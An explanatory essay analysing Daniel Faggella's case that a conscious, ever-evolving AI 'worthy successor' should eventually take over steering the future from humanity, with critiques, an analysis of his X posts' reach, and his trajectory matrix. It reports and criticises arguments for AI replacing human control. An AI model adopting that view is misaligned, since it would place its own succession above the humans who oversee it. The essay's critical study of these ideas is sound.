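# Daniel Faggella's posts and diagrams for a "worthy successor" to humanity

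## The worthy successor idea and where it came from

Daniel Faggella is an AI market researcher and podcast host who argues that advanced artificial intelligence should eventually take over from humanity. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". It would be a posthuman intelligence, meaning one built by or descended from people but no longer human in body or mind, and it would be so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Faggella asks what should come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, whereas most public argument about AGI concerns how to keep it useful and under control.

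Faggella's day job is running Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm he founded that tracks where AI adds business value in large banks, drug companies and retailers. The technology journalist John Koetsier said in *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that Faggella had interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders. Few of them wanted to discuss the end of human dominance. Faggella told Koetsier that most executives, even those with doctorates and long experience in AI, regard the subject as science fiction and expect their children to be using the family lake house in 20 years. He also recalled polling 30 or 40 PhDs on AI risk eight or nine years before the interview. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who dismissed the risk then and now takes it seriously.

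Faggella presents his own views on a podcast, The Trajectory. In his notes to *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he lists the questions the podcast covers: who holds power in AGI and what drives them, what kind of posthuman future is coming or should come, and what to do about it. One series of interviews is called Worthy Successor. Episode 32, with the Columbia University roboticist Hod Lipson, came out on 19 June 2026, according to a directory listing for *The Trajectory*. Faggella also posts frequently on X. SuperX's analytics page, *Get live statistics and analysis of Daniel Faggella's profile on X / Twitter*, lists 42,534 posts and 20,003 followers, and shows a biography that begins "Building momentum towards a Worthy Successor".

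### What counts as worthy

The main text is Faggella's essay "A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI". The term was in public use by 3 May 2024, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, released the podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), which has a 15-minute segment on what a worthy successor is.

Faggella's best-known definition of a worthy successor appears in a journalist's account of a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted part of that account. He holds that the moral aim of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine ...". In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes a drier version that Faggella wrote, which describes something that would exceed the whole human race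 in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value".

These wordings set different tests. Under "gladly prefer", an AI is worthy if you would choose it over humanity after looking at it. The sentence doesn't specify who "you" is, and a room of AI researchers might well choose differently from a random sample of voters. Under the wording in Sutner's article, worthiness depends on the entity's own qualities, and the word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from capability and staying power. That link is doubtful, because a machine could outthink and outlast everyone and still have no experiences, in which case it is hard to see what would make its existence good.

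Faggella closes some of this gap by requiring two traits of a successor, consciousness and autopoiesis.

Consciousness here means the capacity to have experiences. In a talk in New York in September 2025, Faggella suggested that it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, as Sigal Samuel reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He likes to picture it as a flame that humanity happens to carry. An unconscious AI that killed off or outlived humanity would therefore end the thing he most wants to spread, even if it settled many galaxies. No accepted test exists for whether a machine is conscious, and Faggella has only a guess about how to build one that is. He told Koetsier that brain-computer interfaces might help by bringing engineers closer to the workings of neurons.

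Autopoiesis is a term from biology that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the 1970s for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella uses it more broadly, for a mind's ability to keep evolving and to generate new experiences and new value. A conscious AI without it might settle permanently into one pleasant state, and he would count that as a failure too. A remark to Koetsier about his own hopes shows that he ranks this kind of growth above lasting bliss. He thinks the best that people can expect is for a superior intelligence to upload them into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware, where they would live through a trillion years of simulated bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time. Then the intelligence would take the hardware back for "something actually productive".

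### Potentia and axiological cosmism

Faggella thinks a successor should have more of what he calls potentia. He takes the term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persist and that this striving is its power. Faggella uses it for all the powers that help living things persist and reach new kinds of value. A beetle's shell counts because it keeps the beetle alive. So does human speech, which lets people plan together to survive and made new kinds of value possible, such as poetry and law.

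Others define potentia more loosely. David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively takes it to be "the spark of life" and says that Faggella sees replacement as something like a divine mandate. But a spark is either present or absent, and Faggella's case depends on a posthuman mind having far more potentia than people do.

He calls the wider outlook axiological cosmism (axiology is the branch of philosophy that studies value). It holds that intelligence exists to expand what is possible and valuable, and that serving human needs is at most part of that purpose. An axiological cosmist would say that an AI had stalled if it cured every disease, did all the work and kept eight billion people comfortable for a million years but did nothing else, though most people would call that a triumph. In New York, Faggella described a choice between asking "the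 cosmic questions" and asking questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

### The argument step by step

Faggella's reasoning, pieced together from his talks and interviews, runs roughly as follows.

1. **Humanity will not last in its present form.** This is a factual claim, and it comes in a slow version and a fast one. The slow version is that evolution leaves no species as it was. Samuel, who opposes Faggella, grants that much. The fast version is that people will "fade out" not long after AGI arrives, with little control over how. Faggella told Sutner's podcast that this was "most likely, in my opinion". It is a forecast, and a much more contestable one.

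2. **Most possible value is undiscovered.** This looks factual but has a moral judgement inside it. Faggella argues from the past: life went from amino acids to fish with legs to people, and a person's life is far richer than an amino acid's. "Presumably", he told Koetsier, there is as much richness above us as there was between those earlier stages. The inference is a loose one, since nobody can inspect the upper part of the scale. And even if stranger experiences do lie ahead, someone has to decide that they are good. Samuel objects that value is always value to someone and that no cosmic vantage point exists from which to hand it out.

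3. **A greater mind could reach more of it.** This is factual and conditional. Faggella imagines an intelligence that could populate galaxies or even "escape into other dimensions". But intelligence alone does not secure the result, because the mind also has to be conscious and has to keep developing. He accepts this. He told Koetsier that putting "the first thing that smells like strong AI" on a vast number of chips would not automatically produce a worthy successor.

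4. **So the aim should be to build such a mind, and to build it well.** This is the moral conclusion. It does not follow from the other steps without a further premise, which is that value counts equally whoever has it, human or not. "Well" also matters, because it is the reason that Faggella wants countries to coordinate and AI development to slow down.

Much of the disagreement is over the premise about whose value counts. Faggella told Koetsier that his friend Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, thinks posthuman value does not matter. By Faggella's account, Yampolskiy cares about his own consciousness and the continuation of his family line, and no amount of superhuman joy elsewhere would make up for losing them. Faggella thinks this is wrong, but no fact about evolution or computing could settle the question. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's view can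 accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth.

*Why I Am Not a Successionist*, an essay from the AI safety community, makes a different objection, to the evolutionary story. It contrasts humans' evolution from chimp-like ancestors with an invented case in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. They may be better than the chimps by some impartial measure, but they did not evolve from them. Faggella's ladder from amino acids to people describes descent, whereas an AI that replaces people looks more like the llamas. He could reply that only the richness at the top of the ladder ever mattered, but that reply relies on the premise that Yampolskiy rejects.

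The same essay grants that trying to build a worthy AI successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but it rejects choosing the AI because the AI is better. Faggella sometimes sounds as if he only wants to salvage what he can. He told Koetsier that "if we must attenuate, and I suspect we must", he hopes for a pleasant exit. But in the same conversation he called the rise of intelligence beyond humanity "the great moral good". Someone who believes that would want a successor even if humanity were perfectly safe. So his case rests mainly on the moral premise, and the forecast in step 1 adds urgency.

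### Earlier voices

Faggella was not the first to welcome a handover to AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to a "post-biological" world belonging to AIs, "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), has called succession to AI inevitable and said that "we should not resist" it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

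Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a movement to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos. As Samuel reports in Vox, Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and he has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography. Faggella shares Verdon's indifference to biology, but not his faith that the universe will produce a good outcome if people build quickly. He thinks a careless race could easily produce a powerful AI with no qualities that make it worthy of inheriting the future.

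### What "successionism" means

Critics and some supporters now group these views as successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place in steering the future or as the main bearer of moral value. The word's origin is not well documented. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, credits it to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch.

The "or" in that definition joins two ideas that don't have to go together: succession in control, where AI makes the big decisions, and succession in moral value, where AI becomes what matters most. A person can accept AI rule purely for the sake of the people under it. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone building AI at a major lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better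 than everybody dying. By November 2026 a newer word, "handoverism", was circulating for this sort of view. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, defines it as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand AI control of its future, gently and by choice, a definition that does not require AIs to matter more than people.

Succession in value can also start with one person's choice, without anyone handing over the planet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and Succession* imagines a future person who finds a personal AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that the person prefers it to any hypothetical children and lets it carry on as a descendant.

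Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that people would let determine the future of life. He argues that it should have this control because it would be worth more and could bring about more of what is worth having. He therefore holds both kinds of successionism, and his claim about value supports his claim about control.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label excuses too many people. According to Torres, many in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to usurp our biological species, provided that those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Faggella finds that vision "sparkling and lovely" and told Koetsier that he would love to take part in it, but he doubts that a planet-sized intelligence would have any use for him. He pointed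 out that people do not consult goldfinches about criminal law or sewer routes, and he expects a successor to have equally good reasons for not consulting us.

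## What his posts on X say and how far they travel

Faggella argues for a worthy successor in his essays and interviews, but his popular posts on X mostly make fun of people who expect life after AGI to go on much as before, describe the AI labs as rivals for ultimate power, or say that human dominance is ending. His posts about what ought to come after humanity reach far fewer people.

The evidence comes from SuperX, which recorded the text of his posts with their views, likes and replies up to 12 November 2025. He then had 20,003 followers and 42,534 posts, including replies to other people. SuperX lists his 16 most-liked posts and the 16 that drew the most replies, with eight posts on both lists. Neither list is a fair sample, because both overstate how many people he usually reaches and favor subjects that appeal to strangers.

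A day-by-day log of the month from 14 October 2025 gives a better idea of his ordinary output, with 23 posts, not counting replies. The log probably has gaps, since it includes only the first part of a four-part thread. The lists and the log together cover 45 different posts, about 0.1% of his total.

### What he posts about

Complacency about AI is the most common target in Faggella's 16 most-liked posts and the main point of five of them. On 24 November 2023 he wrote that nearly everyone he talks to expects the human condition to be the same in five or ten years. "What serenity these people must know... what peace", he added mockingly.

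More often he quotes an imaginary optimist and answers in a line or two. On 2 April 2025 the optimist was an investor who expected to stay rich after AGI by owning shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. Faggella replied that when the public no longer produces anything, the "public markets" won't really exist either. Behind the pun on "public" is a serious argument that shares are only worth something while exchanges and courts honor them, and that those institutions might not outlast the economic usefulness of the people they serve.

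This format is one-sided because Faggella picks his opponent and gets the last word. On 27 June 2024 he quoted someone who was sure that AGI would care for humans because humans care for cats. He replied by imagining human intelligence doubling repeatedly until "we almost certainly stop caring / have better things to do". He assumes, rather than deduces, that concern for weaker creatures fades as intelligence grows. Someone could as easily guess that concern grows too.

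Faggella borrows from myth and religion when he writes about the labs. On 11 December 2024 he pointed out that Ilya Sutskever could have joined Anthropic when he left OpenAI, and that Mira Murati could have joined Sutskever when she left. Neither did, and Faggella blamed "the AGI ring of sauron", after the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its wearer power over others and corrupts them. He implies that they wanted power but doesn't argue for it. People also start companies because they disagree about research or want to be paid more, and he offers no evidence in the post against those explanations.

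On 11 May 2024, Faggella partly defended OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against the charge of having a messianic complex. He wrote that Altman was "the closest to birthing the sand god" (computer chips are made of silicon, which comes from sand) and suggested that anyone in that position would feel messianic. On 6 November 2025, he explained the heavy investment in AI by calling AGI "what money wishes it was; pure power".

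When he announces the end of human dominance, he relies on bathos, a sudden drop from the grand to the trivial. On 25 April 2023 he quoted someone impressed that OpenAI had gained 100 million users in two months, and replied: "Brother OpenAI is the first company to permanently end the anthropocene lol". The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age in which humans dominate the planet.

In December 2023 he posted that he used to expect about ten years of life in personalized AI worlds, but now expected a few months of AIs frothing up the internet. Both timetables end with "Then, AGI eats us". On 5 November 2025 he wrote that technological evolution would "shred humanity and the human condition entirely in the next 10-30 years lol".

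The "lol" lets Faggella state an extreme forecast without having to defend it. It also hides how he feels about the forecast. Someone who knew him only from these posts could take him for a doomsayer, and would not learn that he thinks the end of human rule might be the best thing that ever happened.

Faggella's posts about a successor are longer and have fewer jokes. Only one of the 23 posts in the log uses the phrase "worthy successor". In that post, on 6 November 2025, he announced that he had recorded a Worthy Successor interview with the economist Robin Hanson, and he spent more than 200 words on one of Hanson's ideas. Hanson argues that something you value probably won't survive by default, and that the best way to preserve it is to tie it to something that helps its carriers compete, so that the winners have it too. Love, for example, would last if loving agents outcompeted the others.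 Faggella thought this "absolutely right". It complicates his own position, because he requires a successor to be conscious. If consciousness gives an AI no competitive advantage, Hanson's reasoning implies that competition could eliminate consciousness.

Three other posts in the log argue for part of the case without the name:

- On 25 October 2025 Faggella complained that people who call themselves optimists about AGI only mean that it will treat humans well. He wanted to know whether they were optimistic about "the PROCESS-of-life (of which man is merely part)".
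- On 26 October he announced an essay against accelerationism, whose "worship of entropy" he compared to worshipping the sun. He thought it would not be enough to ensure a good posthuman transition.
- On 5 November he wrote that AGI needs governance but that the West may not have even 25 years to think about it, because "good posthuman trajectories must kick off before civ collapses".

Faggella's philosophical vocabulary appears further down his threads, in replies. Under his accelerationism thread on 27 October, he made his philosophical case for governing AI in a reply to a user named Michael Edward Johnson. The reply had 77 views. In it he defended potestas, the word he pairs with potentia, and defined it as any effort to restrain particular powers in a way that adds to the total potentia of the system. By that standard, a clumsy law is worth having if it leaves the system with slightly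 more potentia than it would have had otherwise.

None of his 16 most-liked posts or his 16 most-replied-to posts argues for a successor by name. The closest is a December 2023 post in which he asked followers which of physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios for the future of AI they thought likely and which they hoped for. Six of the most-liked posts fit none of these types, including some about virtual worlds and a clip of a teacher screaming at students for using ChatGPT.

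### How many people see them

Faggella's most popular post, from 12 May 2024, has little to do with AGI. He wrote that he had spoken at an event on AI risk at United Nations headquarters. He said the organizers cut his material on AI-generated propaganda because it might offend China, and that most other presentations treated white men writing the code as the biggest AI risk. Readers could enjoy this as a complaint about the UN or identity politics without having any view on posthuman minds.

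| Post | Date | Views | Likes | Replies | Replies per like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN event | 12 May 2024 | 627,706 | 5,139 | 87 | 0.017 |
| OpenAI ends the Anthropocene | 25 April 2023 | 241,691 | 1,489 | 23 | 0.015 |
| Ring of Sauron | 11 December 2024 | 233,935 | 1,671 | 63 | 0.038 |
| What will you do after AGI? | 10 April 2024 | 209,612 | 373 | 377 | 1.0 |
| Screaming teacher | 6 November 2025 | 123,904 | 741 | 52 | 0.070 |
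| Goalposts and "the end of man" | 15 October 2025 | 95,690 | 714 | 94 | 0.13 |
| Hanson interview | 6 November 2025 | 1,758 | 44 | 1 | 0.023 |

Most of his posts get far fewer views. The median post in the log had 1,212, about 6 percent of his follower count. Two posts, the screaming teacher and "the end of man", got 87 percent of the views on his 23 posts that month. One of his replies to another user's post, consisting of a slogan, a link and a diagram, got 11,155 views, more than any of the other 21 posts.

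The four posts that argue for a successor, or for part of the case, had 5,017 views between them, or 2 percent of the month's total. The post about the teacher alone had about 25 times as many. The share rises to 3.4 percent if we generously include a post of 29 October in which he praised the biologist Michael Levin for moving humanity toward "more cosmic moral aspirations".

About 1.9 percent of the views on the four successor posts led to a like, against 0.7 percent for the two hits, so the successor posts' smaller reach doesn't show that people dislike them. Their like rate was higher probably because X showed them mainly to people who already follow him and share his interests, while the hits reached strangers who scrolled past. A view on X only means that a post appeared on somebody's screen, so even the UN figure is weak evidence of how many people took in what he wrote.

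### Likes and replies

The UN post drew 0.017 replies per like and the "end of man" post drew 0.13, nearly eight times as many. The difference may reflect controversy, since people are more likely to argue with a forecast of their own extinction than with a joke about the UN.

Two posts can't establish that, and the rest of the table makes it doubtful. Faggella's Anthropocene post also announces the end of human dominance, but its ratio is 0.015, slightly lower than the UN post's. If the subject alone made people argue, that post should have drawn far more replies. His post of 10 April 2024 got about one reply for every like because he asked directly what people would still do after AGI that anyone would consider valuable. The wording of a post probably matters at least as much as its subject. In the "end of man" post, he mocks people for a belief many of his readers may have held, which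 invites them to answer back.

The counts also don't show what the replies contained. The 94 replies could be objections, jokes or a long argument between two users. But the two posts had different ratios of replies to likes, so likes alone would be a poor guide to which of his posts start conversations.

### Elon Musk's "biological bootloader"

Elon Musk, who owns X, had long used "biological bootloader" as a warning about what humanity might turn out to be for machine intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In a post on 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that propagating superintelligence "to the stars is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) that he had recast the warning as a possible success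 while still voicing concern about AI safety.

Musk's post had 5.61 million views, 20,300 likes and 2,600 replies when *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduced it nine days later. It had about nine times the views of Faggella's UN post, 59 times those of his "end of man" post and roughly 3,200 times those of the Hanson announcement, the only one of Faggella's posts in the log to name a worthy successor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Musk's post terrifying, and his response had 31,300 views, about 26 times the median for Faggella's posts.

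Musk's ratio of replies to likes was 0.13, the same as for "the end of man", though that may be coincidence given how different the audiences are. Far more people met the idea of humanity as a stepping stone in Musk's one sentence than in any of Faggella's recorded posts. That gap is mostly due to fame and isn't evidence of whose argument is better. Musk's sentence contains no test of whether a superintelligence deserves the stars, the question Faggella cares about most. Nothing in either man's post suggests that Musk got the idea from Faggella.

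### Testing the goalposts post

Faggella's posts rarely make checkable claims, but his "end of man" post of 15 October 2025 does, at least in part. He writes that skeptics supposedly said three years earlier that AI couldn't multiply two-digit numbers, a year earlier that it would never win the math olympiad, and now that it couldn't solve the Riemann hypothesis. He is amazed that people don't notice where the pattern "eventually leads", which he thinks is "the end of man".

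The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It limits how far the count of primes below any number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, 13 months after Faggella's post, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

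This is a good result for Faggella. He gave no date, but he clearly implied that the latest claim about what AI can't do would be proved wrong like the earlier ones, and it soon was. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So it would be wrong to say that AI solved it alone. But anyone who now says AI can't do it without a mathematician is moving the goalposts in the way Faggella was mocking.

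To conclude from a proof about prime numbers that humanity will end, he needs at least three further claims. The first is that AI will become as good at running companies, armies and governments as it is at mathematics, where software can check whether each step is valid. The second is that AI will then gain control, either because people hand it over or because they fail to prevent it. The third is that this control will end humanity rather than leave people alive and reasonably content. The Riemann proof is weak evidence for the first claim and close to none for the other two.

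The proof weakens one common reason for dismissing Faggella, the expectation that AI will stall well short of the best human minds. Anyone who rejected "the end of man" only for that reason should now be less confident, but the proof gives no reason to reconsider to those who rejected it because they expect people to keep control of powerful AI. Williams asks in the subtitle whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", which is more careful wording because a canary gives miners a warning they can act on. Faggella's "eventually" makes his conclusion very hard to refute, because however long humanity lasts, he can say the end is still on its way.

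The proof also doesn't help show whether a machine would be a worthy successor, since a machine could prove every open conjecture in mathematics without being conscious of any of them.

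## The matrix and the other recurring images

Faggella's short posts leave out most of his reasoning. He conveys more of it through a few images in his talks and interviews: a grid for sorting views on AI, a flame carried by a torch, a ladder of life that continues above humanity, and a pair of charts about screen time. These images are harder to find on X. SuperX shows still pictures on two of his most-liked posts, but neither caption concerns any of these images. In one, from 12 April 2025, he announces "the first quadrillion dollar company in history", and in the other, from 19 February 2025, he mocks people in AI for taking their employer's side.

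### The trajectory matrix

Faggella showed the grid in early 2024 at a conference in Panama City on beneficial general intelligence. Calum Chace and David Wood heard the talk and had him on their podcast soon afterwards. The episode notes for London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024) give the grid's full name as the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. It has three columns for where people hope intelligence will end up and three rows for how they want to get there.

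Faggella explained the column labels to Koetsier. The left-hand column, Preservation, is the view that nobody should ever build anything close to surpassing humanity, whether a strong AI or a brain-computer interface. He says this would take hard rules like those on human cloning. The middle column, Progression, allows enhanced brains and even strong AI, mostly as tools to help people learn and explore the galaxy, while human identity and values stay at the core. The right-hand column, Ascension, is the hope that intelligence will rise as far above us as we have risen above our distant ancestors.

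The top row, Controlled, means very tight national and international regulation. Faggella says this need not be authoritarian, though he sees authoritarianism as the risk. The middle row, Collaborative, is roughly what exists today, with treaties between countries and bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD. The bottom row, Open, means no regulation and open-source development of any technology in any direction.

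Numbers for the columns and letters for the rows give each cell a name, from A1 at the top left to C3 at the bottom right. Here is the grid with some positions filled in:

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled** | Permanent ban on superintelligence; Yampolskiy, at the border with A2 | | |
| **B. Collaborative** | | AI kept as a tool; Bengio | Faggella |
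| **C. Open** | | | e/acc |

Faggella placed Yampolskiy, Bengio and his own view on the matrix, and Koetsier put accelerationists in C3. The ban and the tool position go where they seem to fit Faggella's definitions.

A ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) belongs in A1 only if it is permanent. Someone who wants a ban until engineers can prove such a system safe, and would then happily use it as a tool, belongs in A2. Faggella has trouble placing Yampolskiy, who wants stringent control so that AI remains "a tool at most". He puts Yampolskiy just short of the line between A1 and A2, or perhaps a millimeter past it.

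In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the newsletter version of her Vox article, Samuel reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told Faggella's New York audience in 2025, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" That statement puts him in the Progression column but doesn't show which row he belongs in. B2 suits people who would rely on treaties and regulators like today's. Someone who wanted companies to build the same tools with no regulation would be in C2.

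E/acc's place in the matrix depends on two views. Verdon wants AI built as fast as possible, which puts him in the Open row, and his lack of allegiance to biology puts him under Ascension. Many people who like fast progress hold only the first view. In October 2025, Faggella complained about AGI optimists who meant only that AI would treat humans well. They would be in C2 if they also opposed regulation.

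Faggella told Koetsier that he was "currently" in B3 but that it might make sense to stay in B2 for a while. His goal is ascension, but he stays out of the Open row because he worries about a careless race.

### What the grid separates and what it leaves out

Public debate often pits "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, against "accelerationists". Faggella told Koetsier that this split encourages an us-versus-them attitude and misses much of the variety in people's views. London Futurists argue for the grid in the same way, saying that anyone who sees only two options is missing a much wider set.

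Faggella's own position supports their point. He has the same destination in mind as Verdon but favours much the same method as Bengio, so he fits neither camp. The grid also shows what kind of evidence could settle a given dispute. Proof that arms races produce reckless AI should move Verdon up towards the Collaborative row, but it shouldn't move Carson, because Carson and Faggella disagree about what AI is for.

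The two axes aren't fully independent. Faggella notes that people who favor Preservation drift towards control, since stopping the technology would take a strong authority. C1 is therefore a strange cell, suited to someone who wants humanity kept as it is but wants no rules to ensure that, perhaps because they think strong AI is impossible. A3 is easier to imagine, since a government could run one closely guarded project to build humanity's successor. Neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes that position, which might alarm people in both camps.

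The biggest omission is how likely people think each outcome is. The columns record what people hope for, so two people can share a cell for incompatible reasons. One supporter of a permanent ban might think posthuman joy is worthless, while another might think it would be wonderful but that any attempt to create it has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Better safety research could change the second person's mind but would be irrelevant to the first. The grid also doesn't record whether people think their preferred policy is possible. Koetsier said he understood the appeal of A1 but saw no hope of controlling the technology, and he didn't know where in the matrix he would land.

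The matrix also omits timing, which makes Faggella's own placements inconsistent. He puts Bengio in B2, even though by his account Bengio is open to an eventual, much more gradual ascension. Faggella also wants to spend some time in B2 before going further, but he places himself in B3. He seems to classify Bengio by the next step Bengio would take and himself by his eventual goal. They may still differ, since Bengio wants to keep more of a human core of values, but the matrix makes them look further apart than they are.

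Ascension also covers very different fates for the people alive at the time. In one version, they upload their minds and become part of the greater intelligence. In another, they die out and something else goes on without them. Faggella finds the first lovely but unlikely. Both versions go in the same column, although most people would care more about whether they and their children survive than about anything else on the grid.

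The rows describe how tightly institutions would govern AI, but not who gave them permission. If governments signed a treaty to build a successor against the wishes of most of their citizens, that would still count as Collaborative. Faggella's related concept, the "Political Singularity", involves public awareness but doesn't require a public vote. London Futurists define it as the time when the public realizes that one political question outweighs all others: whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions.

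The columns are numbered one to three and named Preservation, Progression and Ascension, which makes them look like stages of growth, with Faggella's own preference as the highest. A critic could name the same columns Survival, Flourishing and Replacement, and the third would then seem like the one to avoid.

Faggella has a fair answer to some of this. He calls the matrix a "guide for conversation" and says nobody should treat a cell as a permanent identity. He asks people where they sit and then what beliefs about the world led them there, which should bring out their views on probability and timing. These questions don't solve the problem with the names, because people see the names before the conversation starts.

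### The flame and the torch

The New York talk had Faggella's fullest version of the flame image. The flame is consciousness, which he takes to include the capacity for moral value, and humanity is a torch that carries it. Written out as an argument, the image comes to this:

1. Consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. What matters is that the flame burns widely and brightly, whoever carries it.
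3. AI might carry it much further than people can, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine.
4. So if AI turns out to be the better carrier, humanity should let it take over.

The argument relies on the torch image mainly in its second step. Nobody minds which torch holds the fire, but a person's experiences don't pass through them to somebody else. If a woman dies and a happier stranger is born, her happiness has ended and a different happiness has begun. Someone who thinks consciousness is supremely valuable because each conscious life is somebody's own can therefore reject the second step.

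Even if we accept all three premises, they don't show that AI should replace humanity. Lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first, so if conscious AI would be good, that is a reason to have it alongside humanity. To argue for replacement, Faggella also has to claim that the two can't coexist for long, or that the greater mind would make better use of the resources people need to live.

Faggella's modest hopes for the "sugar cube" show that he believes both that people and greater minds can't last side by side and that the greater mind has the better claim. The first belief is a forecast, but the second, which the image was supposed to support, is a judgement about whose needs come first.

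Faggella also changes what the torch stands for. On the podcast that Sutner wrote about, he spoke of "keeping the torch of life alive", where the torch is life, which is to be saved. In New York, the torch was humanity, which might give way. The New York version fits his view better because he requires a successor to be conscious and not merely alive.

### The ladder of life

Faggella's other argument for succession is the ladder from amino acids through fish to people. He extends it upward, hoping that intelligence will keep developing into richer forms of life. The argument supports replacement only if we add a premise he leaves unstated, that a poorer form of life ought to make way wherever a richer one is possible.

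Evolution supports that premise less than the ladder suggests. Most species are extinct, but the kinds of things on the ladder's rungs still exist. Bacteria and fish are abundant, and human bodies depend on amino acids. Richer forms of life have mostly been added to simpler ones, so this history is at least as consistent with people coexisting with greater minds as with people disappearing.

Samuel, who argued in Vox in May 2026 for a new humanism, objects that the ladder assumes a cosmic purpose and moves from "is" to "ought". The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no description of how things are tells you how they should be unless you add a judgement of value. Cancers evolve too, so the fact that life has evolved to be more complex doesn't make further complexity good.

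Faggella has a better reply to Samuel than the ladder suggests. He can say that each step was good because it brought richer experience, not because it happened, and most people already think rich experience is worth having. He also doesn't trust a cosmic purpose to deliver a worthy successor, so that part of Samuel's charge fits Verdon better.

Faggella can also answer her point that value is always value to someone, because a conscious successor would be someone and its joys would be good for it. But that doesn't give people a reason to step aside. If your neighbor enjoys music, food and friendship far more intensely than you do, that doesn't entitle your neighbor to your house. Faggella still needs a principle that would justify people giving up their place to a successor, and neither the history of life nor the value of rich experience supplies one.

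*why i am not a successionist* includes a version of the ladder that avoids the essay's objection that machines wouldn't be our descendants. The argument is that anyone who approves of chimps evolving into humans should also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of the process. If a family were uploaded and evolved at high speed, the result would still be descended from them. Faggella can't easily use this argument, because he doubts that uploaded people would contribute much to what comes next.

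Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the whole outlook for different reasons. In *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she says that people are lonelier, more tired and less sure of the future than ever, and have lost faith in one another as institutions and local networks of care have broken down. She sees anti-humanism as a symptom of these conditions that its supporters present as "a new, more enlightened frame of mind".

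Her criticism extends beyond Faggella, and she may be right about why such ideas are spreading. That wouldn't show they are false, since lonely people can be right about consciousness. But her explanation does weaken the ladder's implication that giving up on humanity is a sign of moral growth.

Faggella explains his opponents' views in much the same way. He told Koetsier that people avoid the subject because they have to kiss their children goodnight, and that those who expect to matter among planet-sized minds have a "childlike belief" that they are special. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describing a cruder version he has met among AI enthusiasts, a feeling that people who favor humans over AI carry "a reprehensible mind virus". If Vallor's diagnosis counts against successionism, then Faggella's also counts against humanism, so it seems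 better to set both aside and go back to the premises.

### Two charts of screen time

Faggella also described two charts to Koetsier. One shows how many hours a day people spend looking at screens, which he thinks leveled off years ago because everyone has to sleep. His own figure is about 16. The other shows the share of those hours that an algorithm fills, which is still rising.

Faggella says that YouTube's AI now picks from existing videos, but that software will soon generate the whole experience from a person's past preferences and bodily responses. His own window in Boston, for example, could show a purple sky and a dragon. He concludes that people will live mostly in worlds made for them alone, a forecast he also made on X in December 2024.

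The rising line equates choosing content with generating it. Someone who watches a recommended video is still watching something a person made, often along with many other people, and that may be part of the appeal. People's taste for recommendations is therefore weak evidence that they will want to spend their days in a private world.

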